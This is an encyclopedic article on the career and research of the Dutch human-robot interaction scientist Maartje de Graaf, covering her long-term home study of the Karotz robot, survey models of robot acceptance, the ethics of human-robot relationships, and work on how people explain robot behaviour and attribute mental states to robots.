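# Maartje de Graaf: career and research on how people accept, understand and treat robots

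## Education, posts and collaborators

Maartje de Graaf (born 1983) is a Dutch communication scientist who studies how people accept, understand and treat robots. She is an associate professor in the Department of Information and Computing Sciences at Utrecht University. She previously earned a doctorate at the University of Twente and held postdoctoral posts there and at Brown University in the United States. Most of her work concerns social robots, which are designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social signals.

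Factory robots, which assemble cars and lift heavy loads, fall outside that definition. Social robots work in education, healthcare and recreation, as the University of Twente noted in *Dutch people not in favour of humanoid robots* (2015), a news item about her doctorate. Some look roughly like people, while others look nothing like us. By January 2019, a visitor to a shop, airport or hospital could run into Pepper or NAO, two humanoid models that talk, according to TU Delft's *Workshop Program 24 + 25 January 2019*.

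Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots deal with each other, and the field's main conference is also called HRI. The field is broad. The 2017 conference in Vienna gave prizes to an animal-like companion robot, small handheld robots for schools and a robotic pillow that helps its owner fall asleep, and its best papers fell into four categories: design, technical advances, theory and methods, and user studies. De Graaf works mostly in user studies, in which researchers put people together with a robot, or give them a description of one, and record what they do and think.

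Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to non-human things, comes up throughout her research. She told the University of Twente in 2015 that people who would agree that a robot is a programmed machine seem to forget this once they are dealing with one, and may come to care for it as they would for a relative. Her later summaries link anthropomorphism to acceptance, the longer process that runs from first hearing of a technology to making it part of everyday life, but they differ on the link. In an older staff profile at Utrecht University, she wrote that anthropomorphic attributions correlate with long-term acceptance. In *Maartje de Graaf*, her speaker's biography for the hotel management school Hotelschool The Hague, she wrote that they can positively influence it. The first claim is safer, because growing fond of a robot may be what leads someone to talk about it as a person.

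### Twente: from business communication to robots in the home

De Graaf spent six years working for commercial organisations and studying in the evenings, and in 2005 earned a Bachelor of Business Administration in Communication Management from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. According to the University of Twente, she was still looking for a career that suited her when she enrolled there as a full-time student. She graduated in 2011 with a Master of Science in communication (her biographies call the subject Media Communication) and stayed for a doctoral project on whether people would accept social robots in their homes.

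The University of Twente awarded de Graaf a doctorate on 26 June 2015. Jan van Dijk supervised the thesis, with Somaya Ben Allouch as co-supervisor. In the thesis, *Living with robots*, de Graaf argued that social robots will not spread successfully through society unless researchers investigate their long-term acceptance in people's homes.

Ben Allouch had been part of this work from the beginning. In 2011, the year de Graaf received her master's degree, she and Ben Allouch published a conference paper with T. Klamer about a social robot called Harvey. Two later papers by de Graaf and Ben Allouch also have Harvey in their titles. The two later wrote about robots in eldercare, people's anxiety towards robots and the roles people would give a robot at home. Ben Allouch's own field was technology for health and care, and by 2017 she was a lector in it at Saxion. Lector is the Dutch title for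 a research professor at a university of applied sciences.

Van Dijk is a communication scientist known for his work on the digital divide, the gap between people who have and use digital technology and those who do not. He worked with the other two on the long-term home study and on the papers that developed theory from its results, including a framework of the phases of acceptance (2018) and a model of why people would want a robot at home (2019). Both were published after de Graaf had left Twente, so their dates make her time there look longer than it was.

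She stayed in Twente's Department of Communication Science as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015 and 2016. She planned to study whether the relationships some users form with a social robot benefit their psychological well-being. In 2016 she published a sole-authored article on the ethics of such relationships.

### Brown: how people explain what a robot does

In January 2017 de Graaf moved to Brown University on a Rubicon grant, according to the University of Twente's *Best paper award for research on human-robot interaction*. The Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research (NWO), the national research funder, gives Rubicon grants to recent PhDs so they can work abroad.

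At Brown, de Graaf worked in both the Department of Cognitive, Linguistic and Psychological Sciences and the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative, a multidisciplinary centre. Some biographies mention only one of them. Robohub's *25 women in robotics you need to know about* (2017) lists her as a postdoctoral research associate in the department and reports that she joined the initiative. The link was probably Bertram Malle, who had been a professor in the department since 2008, according to Robohub's *Bertram Malle*, and co-directed the initiative with the computer scientist Michael Littman.

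Malle was de Graaf's most important collaborator in these years. According to the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative's *HCRI Staff*, he studies how people judge whether an act was intentional, infer what someone else is thinking, explain behaviour and assign blame. That work had begun with how people judge other people. De Graaf extended it to robots, studying whether people explain a robot's behaviour the way they explain a person's and, if not, where the explanations differ. She and Malle published on this from 2017 to 2019. With Elizabeth Phillips, another postdoctoral researcher at the initiative, and Daniel Ullman, they also studied what people expect a robot to look like.

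When de Graaf moved from Twente to Brown, her research shifted from whether people would keep a robot to what they think is going on inside it.

De Graaf gained two further collaborators, the roboticist Anca Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke, through a workshop at the HRI conference in Chicago in March 2018. *Explainable Robotic Systems* (2018), which they wrote with de Graaf and Malle, set out the workshop's programme. The four argued that anyone who deals with a robot forms a mental model of it, a working idea of what it will do next and why. People base that model on their experience with living beings, so it may be wrong for a machine. Somebody who sees a robot turn its head towards a cup, for example, might assume that it has noticed the cup and will steer around it, even though the head movement has nothing to do with the robot's sensors. A person with a wrong model will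 trust the robot too much or too little. The remedy they proposed was to find out what people infer from a robot's behaviour, then give robots behaviour that leads people to the right inferences, so that their trust matches what the machine can do.

After Brown, de Graaf continued this work with Ziemke and Sam Thellman, who both work at Linköping University in Sweden. In 2022 the three published a systematic review of research on mental-state attribution to robots, which means describing or treating a robot as if it had beliefs, desires, intentions or feelings. Thellman and de Graaf then studied a narrower question, what people think a robot knows about the people around it, in a 2023 workshop paper and a 2024 experiment.

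### Utrecht: a communication scientist among computer scientists

De Graaf's time at Brown ended in 2018. The Delft workshop programme for 24 January 2019 lists her at Utrecht University, with a talk on making robot behaviour more intuitive. She was an assistant professor in 2019 and later received tenure. On 26 March 2025, she announced on Bluesky that she had been promoted to associate professor (De Graaf, 2025). Her current staff page, Utrecht University's *Dr. M.M.A. (Maartje) de Graaf*, places her in the Human-Centered Computing group and describes her expertise as a mix of robotics, interaction design, psychology, social cognition and communication studies.

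De Graaf's description of social robots suggests why a computing department would want a communication scientist. In *Maartje de Graaf*, her profile for 4TU.Ethics, a centre on the ethics of technology shared by four Dutch universities, she wrote that these robots simulate social agency and that their makers explicitly design them to provoke social and emotional responses. If so, a robot that works exactly as programmed can still fail because someone responds to it in a way nobody intended, which an engineer cannot discover by inspecting the robot.

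De Graaf observed in Utrecht University's *Maartje de Graaf included in ‘Inspiring Fifty NL’* that the social sciences have theories of how people interact with one another, but it is uncertain whether these apply to people and robots or whether the field needs new ones. Designers can copy what works between humans if people bring the same social habits to robots, but otherwise the copied behaviour may fail or mislead. De Graaf has tested parts of this question. In 2020 she and two co-authors, P.C. Velner and P.P.G. Boersma, asked in the title of a paper on robot speech whether intonation works the same as with people.

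De Graaf described herself as a social scientist in the field of human-robot interaction in 2017, and as a communication scientist in her 4TU.Ethics profile. More recently she has called herself a social roboticist with expertise in communication science. Her stated focus has also shifted from relationships with robots to robots that make mistakes, with applications in hospitality, child healthcare and settings where people and robots work together.

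Judith Masthoff, the professor in the group de Graaf joined, returned to the Netherlands in 2018 after more than twenty years in Britain. She studies personalization, the automatic adaptation of a system to its user. In ICT Research's *Mastering the art of adaptivity* (2025), she described the group's aim as designing new interaction technologies for intelligent systems, with applications from e-learning and emotional support to recommender systems. Masthoff and de Graaf have written together on social robots in child and family care. Anouk Neerincx was the first author on much of that work. Utrecht University's *Members of the HCC group* lists her among the group's graduated PhD students. Neerincx took the robots out of the laboratory to a waiting room and a group vaccination day for children, and worked with future users to design one for child healthcare.

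Baptist Liefooghe, a psychologist at Utrecht University, works with de Graaf on trust repair, which covers what a robot says or does to regain a person's trust after a failure. They presented a workshop paper on it in 2023 and co-wrote a long article in 2025 with four others, including first author T.M. Nagy. Shuyi Pan, one of de Graaf's doctoral students, has extended de Graaf's older interest in relationships to chatbots, and the two have written a paper on reciprocity between people and chatbots.

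De Graaf also worked outside the group with Frank Hindriks, a philosopher, and Koen Hindriks, an artificial intelligence researcher who held posts at Delft and the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. Together they wrote a survey study of who would be willing to grant rights to robots, first as a conference paper in 2021 and then as a journal article in 2022. The study required a philosopher's account of what a right is, a technical view of what robots might become, and her own experience of surveying the public.

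### Editorial work and recognition

De Graaf has co-edited three special issues of journals. In 2020 she, Ben Allouch and Selma Šabanović edited one on "mutual shaping", the idea that robots and the society around them influence each other's development. In 2021 she and the three other organisers of the Chicago workshop edited an issue of *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* with the same title as the workshop. It opened with their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Explainable Robotic Systems* (de Graaf, Dragan and colleagues, 2021). In 2023 she and three other editors produced an issue on personalization in human-robot communication. She also helped with publicity as a member of the organising team for the 2025 HRI conference in Melbourne.

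Her main research prize came from the same conference in 2017, when *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, which she wrote with Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, was one of two papers to win the best paper award for user studies. The three researchers placed 70 autonomous robots in people's homes for six months and collected the reasons some people refused the robot or gave it up. The conference's announcement gives de Graaf's affiliation as Brown, where she had been for about two months, but the research came from Twente.

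By her count, she won a second best-paper award from RO-MAN, a yearly symposium on communication between robots and humans, for the 2024 experiment with Thellman. In 2025 her paper with Pan received an honorable mention at CHI, the large annual conference on human-computer interaction. It was her first paper there.

Two other honours recognised her as a role model rather than for a particular study. Robohub, a robotics news site, put her on its 2017 list of 25 women in robotics, which it publishes each year on Ada Lovelace Day. In May 2019, Inspiring Fifty Netherlands named her among fifty women chosen as examples for girls and women considering a career in technology. Silicon Canals' *Inspiring Fifty NL 2019* (2019) has the full list, on which executives and company founders far outnumber academics. Eleven judges picked the fifty from more than 200 nominations, according to TU Delft's *Aimee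 van Wynsberghe one of 'InspiringFifty' women in tech* (2019). Van Wynsberghe, a robot ethicist, was on both lists with de Graaf.

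## Long-term acceptance of robots at home

De Graaf's research on robots in the home distinguishes adoption, the initial decision to obtain a technology and start using it, from acceptance, which is a long process. Somebody who buys a robot, plays with it for a week and then leaves it in a cupboard has adopted it but not accepted it. According to *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018), most earlier research explained adoption, and few studies followed people into the period when they decide whether to keep using the technology. In her dissertation, de Graaf asked why people continue or stop using a social robot at home.

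The first evidence came from interviews with elderly people who lived with Harvey, a social robot for health promotion that researchers in the European project SERA installed in their homes. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Klamer analysed the interviews in *Sharing a life with Harvey* (2015). They argued that a robot's permanent presence brings out problems that a one-day laboratory session is unlikely to reveal and that even a series of short sessions may miss. This is plausible, because visitors to a laboratory talk to the robot at a researcher's request, whereas people at home live with it every day and don't have to talk to it. The study was exploratory, so it could suggest what matters to people who live with a robot but not how much each factor matters across a population.

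### What people expect before they have a robot

*Why Would I Use This in My Home?* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2019) presents a model of what makes people intend to use a social robot at home. De Graaf and her Twente colleagues tested it with a survey whose sample resembled the Dutch population. In December 2013 they invited 4,750 people, of whom 1,248 completed the 80-item questionnaire. They dropped 86 who gave the same answer throughout, which left 1,162 (the abstract gives 1,168). Respondents read only a short description of a machine that might do chores, answer questions or offer social support, and then rated statements about it on seven-point scales.

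The model builds on the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, what people do depends mainly on what they intend to do, and their intention depends on their attitude (whether they think doing it would be good or bad), the subjective norm (whether people who matter to them expect it) and perceived control (whether they think they could do it). In its simplest form this is a weighted sum:

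intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived control

The weights differ from one behaviour to another, and researchers estimate them from data. For example, a widow might like the idea of a robot and feel able to operate it, but still not intend to get one because her children would think it silly.

De Graaf and her colleagues preferred this theory to the usual models of technology acceptance. The best known, the technology acceptance model of 1989, explains use by how useful and easy to use people think a technology is, and assumes that all other factors work through those two beliefs. The later unified theory of acceptance and use of technology adds social influence and practical conditions, but its developers chose the best predictors from eight earlier theories without explaining why those factors matter. Researchers had also validated both models on work tools in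 workplaces, whereas people may have a robot at home for fun. Two existing models of robot acceptance were based on the unified theory, but one had been tested only in eldercare and the other only on students, and both relied on data pooled from different groups without a check that the groups were alike.

The researchers thought the theory of planned behaviour had gaps too, because it leaves out emotion and treats other people's influence only as pressure. They therefore divided attitudes into practical ones, such as ease of use, and pleasure-related ones, such as enjoyment and companionship. They also separated social norms (other people's interest in robots, and the status a robot might bring) from personal norms (privacy, trust and worries about robots' effect on society).

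De Graaf and her co-authors planned to group about twenty factors under five broad headings and estimate the links between the headings, but this model did not fit the data. The estimated correlation between practical attitudes and control beliefs was 1.086, which is impossible for a real correlation and suggests that the model did not separate the two. They then estimated links between the individual factors instead. This meant using the same data twice, as they acknowledged, so the results are best read as exploratory.

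They reported each link as a path coefficient, β. A standardised β is the number of standard deviations by which one factor changes when another rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same. Expected enjoyment had by far the largest direct effect on the intention to use a robot (β = 0.531), followed by people's confidence in their ability to use it (0.267). Expected status had a small positive effect (0.100), and privacy concern had a very small negative effect (−0.059).

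Usefulness is missing from that list because respondents' answers about it overlapped so much with their answers about intention to use a robot that the analysis merged the two. The researchers explained the overlap by saying that people treat "is it useful?" and "would I use it?" as one question, and they concluded that usefulness is a requirement for acceptance. That may be right, and the home studies also suggest it, but this survey cannot show that one leads to the other because it could not separate them.

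Norms affected intention mostly indirectly. Respondents who thought other people would find a robot interesting felt much more able to use it (0.733), safer around it (0.617) and more trusting of it (0.511), but this belief did not directly raise their intention to use one. People who felt able to use a robot also expected to enjoy it more (0.465). Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an indirect effect on intention of about 0.20 through confidence alone (0.733 × 0.267) and a further 0.18 or so through confidence and then enjoyment (0.733 × 0.465 × 0.531). Each is nearly double the direct effect of status. However, the direction of these effects is an assumption, because respondents answered all the questions at one time. Confident people may simply suppose that others share their interest, and the researchers accepted that different models could fit the data equally well.

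After the thesis defence, the University of Twente advised developers to promote social robots as status symbols. The survey only weakly supports this advice. The direct effect of status was small, and people who expected a robot to raise their status also trusted it less (−0.264) and felt more anxious about talking to it (0.309).

Respondents who expected a robot to be more sociable had a slightly lower intention to use it (−0.099), the most surprising finding because sociability is supposed to set these robots apart. The answers were inconsistent, however. Respondents who expected more companionship thought a robot would adapt less well to their needs (−0.239), but those who expected more sociability thought it would adapt better (0.211). The negative effect on intention is also calculated with expected enjoyment held constant, so it leaves out any benefit sociability has by making a robot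 more enjoyable.

De Graaf and her co-authors considered three explanations. People may really not want sociable robots, they may be afraid of something unfamiliar, or they may be embarrassed to admit that they would like a machine's company, as people once were about watching television for company. To support the third explanation, they cited an earlier online study in which people reported positive associations with robots while an indirect measure picked up negative ones. The study shows that people's stated and unstated views can differ, but it suggests that people hide a dislike of robots, whereas the third explanation is that they hide a wish for a robot's company.

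The home studies, whose participants had a robot, provide better evidence against taking the survey at face value. Participants talked to the robot and named it, and some wanted longer conversations than it could manage. Others felt uneasy when it spoke unprompted, and turned its social features down as far as possible. The researchers still recommended making robots more sociable, but because people were so divided, it seems safer to recommend letting owners choose how much a robot talks.

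### Six months with a rabbit

The main home study, which also produced the prize-winning paper on non-use, ran from October 2012 to May 2013. The robot was Karotz, a 30-centimetre rabbit with an internet connection, movable ears and a light in its belly. It read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and occasionally made random remarks, which the researchers included to make it seem more alive. They collected data from the 70 households six times. They also held 97 interviews with people from 21 of the households and sorted what the participants said into 1,663 coded experiences.

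De Graaf and colleagues used the interviews to test a framework of six phases of acceptance. The framework draws on domestication theory, which describes how households give a technology a place and a meaning in their lives, and on the theory of how innovations spread. The phases need not come in strict order, and people may be in two at once, return to an earlier one or drop out. The researchers timed each round of interviews for when they expected a phase to begin.

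| Phase | Time of interview | People interviewed | Most common experience in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 weeks before arrival | 21 | Anticipation (36%) |
| Encounter | Day of arrival | 21 | Recognising benefits (19%) |
| Adoption | 2 weeks after | 18 | Exploration (21%) |
| Adaptation | 1 month after | 17 | Exploration (15%) |
| Integration | 2 months after | 13 | Becoming familiar (21%) |
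| Identification | 6 months after | 7 | Becoming familiar (22%) |

In the expectation phase, people tried to imagine life with the robot rabbit and compared it with things they knew, such as a media player or an alarm clock. Anticipation fell from 36% of coded experiences to 15% on the day the robot arrived, and to 0% two weeks later. In the encounter phase, when people first met the robot, they talked most about what it might do for them, such as giving the weather forecast so they didn't have to turn on a computer. In the adoption phase, they tried things out, often unsuccessfully, and showed the robot to friends.

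In the adaptation phase, people fit the technology to their own needs. Personalising the robot rose from 3% to 11% of experiences; one man, for example, set it to give the weather forecast every morning and evening. In the integration phase, the robot became part of a routine. Mentions of fixed routines rose from 2% to 10%, and people said they no longer noticed it much. In the identification phase, a technology becomes a personal object as well as a useful one. Emotional attachment reached 8% in the last round, after never exceeding 2%. One young woman compared the robot to a pet and called it part of the family, but a student in the same round had begun to find it boring.

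The researchers concluded that the framework held, but the study's design made that result more likely. They based the codes partly on their own descriptions of the phases, and some interview questions depended on which phase a participant was supposed to have reached. For example, someone asked to describe a regular day with the robot will naturally talk about routines. Finding that people anticipate a robot most before it arrives also does little to test the framework.

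The results that differed from the researchers' expectations are more informative. They had expected people to discuss the robot with others mainly before it arrived, but this peaked at 13% two weeks afterwards. At six months, participants still talked more about being used to the robot and fitting it into their lives than about being attached to it. De Graaf and colleagues accepted that the participants had not fully reached the identification phase, but argued that the pace depends on the technology. Smartphone users in another study had settled into regular use after four weeks, and research on habits had found that they took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the framework harder to disprove, because researchers can always say that a missing phase is late.

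De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) reported in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* that, overall, people's opinions of the robot fell at first and recovered after longer use. They linked the recovery to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like a new thing more as it becomes familiar. Before people had the robot, they relied on their experience with other technology to judge whether they could live with one. Afterwards, they gave more weight to how useful, attractive and enjoyable it was, and how much it felt like company.

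Most participants did not find Karotz useful, and they stopped using it or went back to a device that did the same job better. Some had expected it to do more, and there were also irritations, such as having to press a button before speaking to it. De Graaf and colleagues concluded from people's reasons for stopping that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to get through the first weeks, and has to do something people need if they are to keep it longer.

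### How far the results can be trusted

The number of people interviewed fell from 21 to 7, which affects how to interpret the later rise in evaluations. De Graaf and colleagues noted that by the integration phase those who rejected the robot had left, and that the remaining participants were more positive. When people who dislike a robot leave a study, the average opinion rises even if nobody changes their mind. The later rise could therefore come from familiarity, from selection or from both. Only scores from the same people, followed from beginning to end, can separate the two.

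The percentages for the last phase are also based on little data. They are shares of coded experiences, not of people, and 8% of the 194 experiences in that round is about fifteen passages from seven participants. This is enough to show that some people grow attached to a simple talking rabbit, but not to estimate reliably how many would.

Karotz spoke no Dutch, so participants had to use English or German. One man tried to teach it some Dutch and found it difficult. More participants might have kept using a robot that spoke their own language. On the other hand, they had volunteered and paid nothing, and those who completed both the interviews and the questionnaires could keep the robot, which gave them a reason to stay in the study. The researchers acknowledged that real buyers would face costs and risks that their participants did not, and that Karotz could do rather little. They explained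 that research robots were not yet reliable enough to leave in a home without an expert.

More recent work supports the practical conclusions better than the optimistic ones. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots in real homes, most of them with older people. Usefulness encouraged use in 36 studies. Poor performance was an obstacle in 23 and unmet expectations were an obstacle in 20, similar to the reasons people stopped using Karotz. These counts show how often a factor came up, not how strong it was, and most of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. Few lasted longer than three months, so de Graaf's six-month study is still unusually long.

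The review found seven studies in which people grew more comfortable with the robot or more attached to it over time, and two in which the robot lost its novelty. In 11 studies, participants said that such robots were for someone else, typically someone older or lonelier. This fits the idea that people do not like to admit wanting a robot's company, though some participants may have been right that they did not need one.

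Zhao and McEwen (2025) report a more hopeful case in *The robot that stayed*. In 2021, twenty families with a child aged three to six hosted a robot that helped the child with reading. Four years later the researchers reached 19 of the families, and 18 still had the robot, although the children had outgrown its lessons. Some used it to play music, and others kept it as a memento or treated it as a member of the household. Almost every family took part in the follow-up, so dropout cannot explain this result, though it might explain the Karotz result. But keeping a robot takes much less effort than using it, and parents also keep toys such as teddy bears. The families reached something like de Graaf's identification phase, in which the robot is a personal object, after its original use had ended. Her framework treats attachment as growing out of regular use, and these families' experience suggests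 that attachment can continue after that use ends.

### Companions, friends and butlers

De Graaf found in her dissertation that before living with a robot, people tended to deny that they would form a relationship with it, but afterwards some acknowledged that they had. In *An Ethical Evaluation of Human–Robot Relationships* (de Graaf, 2016), she considered whether there is anything wrong with such relationships.

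De Graaf starts from Aristotle, who saw friendship as part of a good life. In the best kind of friendship, each person wants what is good for the other for the other's own sake, and each sees virtue in the other. This requires two moral equals. She considers a looser version, in which the user only has to perceive goodwill in the robot, but concludes that a robot cannot be a friend in Aristotle's sense because it gives nothing back. She proposes companionship instead, which requires only a desire for company. The emotional bond then runs only from the person to the robot.

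The main objection is that even this relies on deception. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that people who are happy with a robot because they credit it with qualities it lacks are deluded, and that failing to see the world accurately is a moral failure. De Graaf replies that people can enjoy treating something as if it were alive without believing that it is, as children do with dolls. She adds that people deceive each other all the time, by hiding their feelings to be kind or to get something, and that this is worse when they do it on purpose. She concludes that a relationship with a robot is not intrinsically wrong, as long as the robot provides what its user believes is appropriate care.

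The first reply, which distinguishes acting "as if" from real belief, is convincing for a healthy adult with a talking rabbit robot but less convincing for someone with dementia. De Graaf also grants that this distinction may fade as robots improve. The second reply, that a robot has no intention to deceive, is weaker because its designers may have one. She writes that designers would have to create an illusion of virtue, and she warns that companies could exploit people's dependence on their products.

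The user's satisfaction can't settle the matter either. De Graaf worries that if robots take over enough of the work of eldercare, human carers may stop visiting. An old man could then be quite content with his robot and still be worse off because nobody comes any more. She insists that robots should not replace human relationships, and she fears that people used to a machine's narrow emotional range may come to expect less of each other. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and she calls for observing people and robots in everyday surroundings over long periods. Her Karotz interviews recorded how attached people were to the rabbit, but not whether they saw less of their friends.

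Her advice on design was more cautious than her ethics. The University of Twente reported in 2015 that most Dutch people wanted a robot to have some human traits but remain clearly distinct from a person, and that they were keenest on a robot butler. De Graaf warned that a robot that looks too human raises expectations it cannot meet. The later review partly supports her. Seeing a robot as humanlike or animal-like helped people accept it in 27 of the 39 studies but hindered acceptance in 14, in some of those because the robot did not meet expectations. A less human appearance might also make it harder to mistake a robot for someone who cares, but it would not prevent attachment. Some owners of Karotz, which looked like a rabbit, did not want to give it up.

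## How people explain robots' behavior and attribute minds to them

Some people who lived with Karotz talked to it and named it. This is weak evidence of what they thought was going on inside it, because people also talk to plants. At Brown, de Graaf studied what people think goes on inside a robot by looking at how they explain what it does. When people explain an action by what somebody wanted or thought, they are attributing mental states. Their explanations of a robot's behaviour are therefore evidence about the mind they attribute to it, even if nobody has asked them about minds.

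### Malle's theory of explanation

De Graaf took her categories from Malle's theory of how people explain human behaviour, which starts by distinguishing intentional from unintentional behaviour. People consistently agree on which behaviours are intentional, according to *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), which reproduces a diagram of the theory adapted from de Graaf and Malle. According to the computer scientist Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), people regard a behaviour as intentional only if they think that the agent wanted something, believed that the behaviour would achieve it, and believed that it could carry out the behaviour in the circumstances.

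People explain unintentional behaviour by its causes. For intentional behaviour they mostly use a reason explanation, which gives the beliefs or desires the agent based the action on. They can also give a causal history of reasons, meaning the background that led the agent to have those beliefs or desires, or an enabling factor, meaning whatever allowed the action to succeed.

Suppose a home robot brings an old woman a glass of water and knocks over a vase on the way. Someone might explain what happened in any of these ways:

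| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | It knocked over the vase because a wheel slipped. |
| Desire reason, with a mental verb | It brought the water because it wants her to drink enough. |
| Desire reason, without a mental verb | It brought the water so that she would drink enough. |
| Belief reason, with a mental verb | It brought the water because it thinks she is thirsty. |
| Belief reason, without a mental verb | It brought the water because she is thirsty. |
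| Causal history of reasons | It brought the water because its makers designed it to look after old people. |
| Enabling factor | It managed to bring the water because it has a good gripper. |

A desire reason is the outcome the robot wants, and a belief reason is what it believes to be true. The robot's design counts as causal history because it explains why the robot has such aims, whether or not the robot considered its makers when it fetched the glass.

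The belief reason without a mental verb is the most interesting for research on robots, because it lets a speaker attribute a belief to a robot without using a word such as "thinks", and perhaps without noticing. "Because she is thirsty" mentions only the woman, but her thirst can explain the robot's chosen action only if the robot has somehow registered that she is thirsty.

The same sentence can also describe a mere cause. A speaker who sees the robot as a vending machine might mean that the woman's thirst set off a sensor and the sensor set off the motors. The sentence gives a reason only if the speaker thinks the robot chose to bring the water, and the wording alone may not show that. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) uses finer categories, separating desires, as in "The robot wants to look after the user's health", from explanations that refer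 only to surroundings the robot can perceive. This reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because seeing can also be a mental state or just a sensor reading.

### Why a robot should explain itself like a person

De Graaf and Malle first applied the theory to machines in a 2017 conference paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

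1. People understand and explain each other's actions in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. People attribute human traits to artificial agents, and will treat most autonomous systems as intentional agents.
3. They will therefore expect such systems to explain their actions in the same terms.
4. An explanation gives people the understanding and trust they are looking for only if it uses terms in which they already think.
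5. Autonomous systems should therefore explain their intentional actions by reasons, and their unintentional behaviour by causes.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller drew on the idea that people who attribute human traits to machines will also expect human-like explanations from them. He argued that models of how people explain themselves to each other are a good starting point for designing machines that explain their decisions. De Graaf still defended this conclusion in 2023, when she and Thellman complained in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that researchers often relied on their own intuitions about what makes a machine understandable.

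The second premise is an empirical claim, which de Graaf and Malle's next two papers address. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, 2025) supports the premise with more recent evidence involving machines that look nothing like people.

The fourth premise seems weaker, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still mislead. If the robot brings water every two hours because of a timer, "I thought you were thirsty" is a natural explanation but a false one. It would encourage the woman to expect the robot to notice when she is thirsty at other times. De Graaf could reply that the language of reasons doesn't have to be inaccurate. The robot could say that she last drank two hours ago and that it wants her to drink regularly, which is close to what its program does. But then the explanation has to match the program as well as how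 the listener thinks, and the argument from what people expect supports only the second requirement.

Thellman and de Graaf's argument is also about ordinary users. They accept that engineers need other kinds of explanation, such as a decision tree, to trace and verify what a system did.

Thellman and de Graaf list several problems beyond choosing the right category, even when the robot is explaining itself to ordinary users. The robot has to distinguish its intentional actions from its accidents, or it will give a reason for accidentally knocking over a vase. It has to leave most things out, because people don't want to hear every goal and rejected option it tracked. People who ask why it did one thing often mean why it didn't do another. A user who asks "Why did you bring water?" may want to know why the robot didn't bring tea, and a person would usually guess this from the situation. The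 robot must refer to objects in a way the user can recognise, although it perceives the room differently. It must also choose a good moment to speak, since a badly timed explanation may make people think worse of it.

### Comparing explanations of people and robots

To test whether people explain robots' behaviour as they explain humans' behaviour, researchers need comparable behaviours. If people consider an action deliberate when a human does it but accidental when a robot does it, they will explain the human's action by reasons and the robot's by causes. This difference would come from how they classified the action, and would show little about how they explain robots in general.

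In a two-page 2018 paper, *People's Judgments of Human and Robot Behaviors*, de Graaf and Malle looked for behaviours that people judge alike whether a human or a robot performs them, for instance in how intentional they seem. They found what the subtitle calls "a robust set of behaviors and some discrepancies". The robust set gave them material for a fair comparison between humans and robots.

*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) used Malle's categories to compare how people explained human and robot behaviour in their own words. People used the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans, including reasons, though not always at the same rates. Thellman and de Graaf later cited the study as evidence that people apply these tools to robots spontaneously.

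This supports the second premise of the 2017 argument better than a questionnaire would. Asking people to rate the statement "the robot has beliefs" prompts them to think about robots' minds, perhaps for the first time. Participants in this study only had to say why a robot did something, which they could do without mentioning a mind, yet they often attributed mental states to it. However, the study used matched behaviours, and explanations of humans and robots are most likely to differ for behaviours that people judge differently. The study may therefore make the explanations look more alike than they are in everyday life.

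### What 155 studies found

After de Graaf moved to Utrecht, she and her two colleagues at Linköping reviewed the wider literature in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022). The review covered 155 empirical studies from several disciplines, including psychology, neuroscience and computer science. They found that people's tendency to attribute mental states to robots depends partly on the person, including their age and motivation, and partly on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. People attribute mental states most readily to humans, then to robots, then to computers, but this order appears to depend on whether the agent interacts socially.

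The review also found conflicts between studies, which the three traced to different sources of evidence. Some researchers ask people what they think of a robot, and others record non-verbal behaviour or brain activity. A person might, for example, deny that a robot can see anything and still turn to look where it is looking. It is not obvious which response better reflects what the person thinks, so running more studies with either method can't alone resolve the disagreement.

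Galvez and Hanono (2024) went through 501 papers in search of valid and reliable self-report measures of the minds people attribute to humanoid robots. They included only 11 and found no standard measure. Most of the measures they reviewed treated mental-state attribution as one factor of another concept, so a high score might partly reflect other impressions of the robot.

Researchers agree less about the vocabulary. Thellman and colleagues concluded that researchers on robots use many terms, such as "mind perception" and "theory of mind", but mean much the same by them. Two years later, *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024), written by experts from various disciplines, described the terminology as inconsistent and proposed a shared set of concepts. That paper covers mental-state attribution in general, so both assessments could be right.

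### Does the robot know that someone is tricking it?

Almost all of this research concerned first-order mental states, which are about things in the world. For example, Pepper might believe that a ball is under the red cup. A second-order belief is about somebody's mental state, as when Pepper believes that a person wants to trick it.

In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (2024), Thellman, Koenders and two colleagues, including de Graaf, tested whether people attribute second-order beliefs to robots. In an online study, 155 participants watched a video in which a humanoid robot kept track of a ball under one of two cups. Twice, a person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Afterwards, 19% of participants predicted that the robot would find the ball. The researchers took this prediction as implicit attribution of a second-order belief, reasoning that a robot that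 had been looking away could find the ball if it realised what the person was trying to do.

That interpretation is plausible, but some participants may have thought the robot could hear the ball or had a camera on the back of its head. It would then need no beliefs about the person's intentions.

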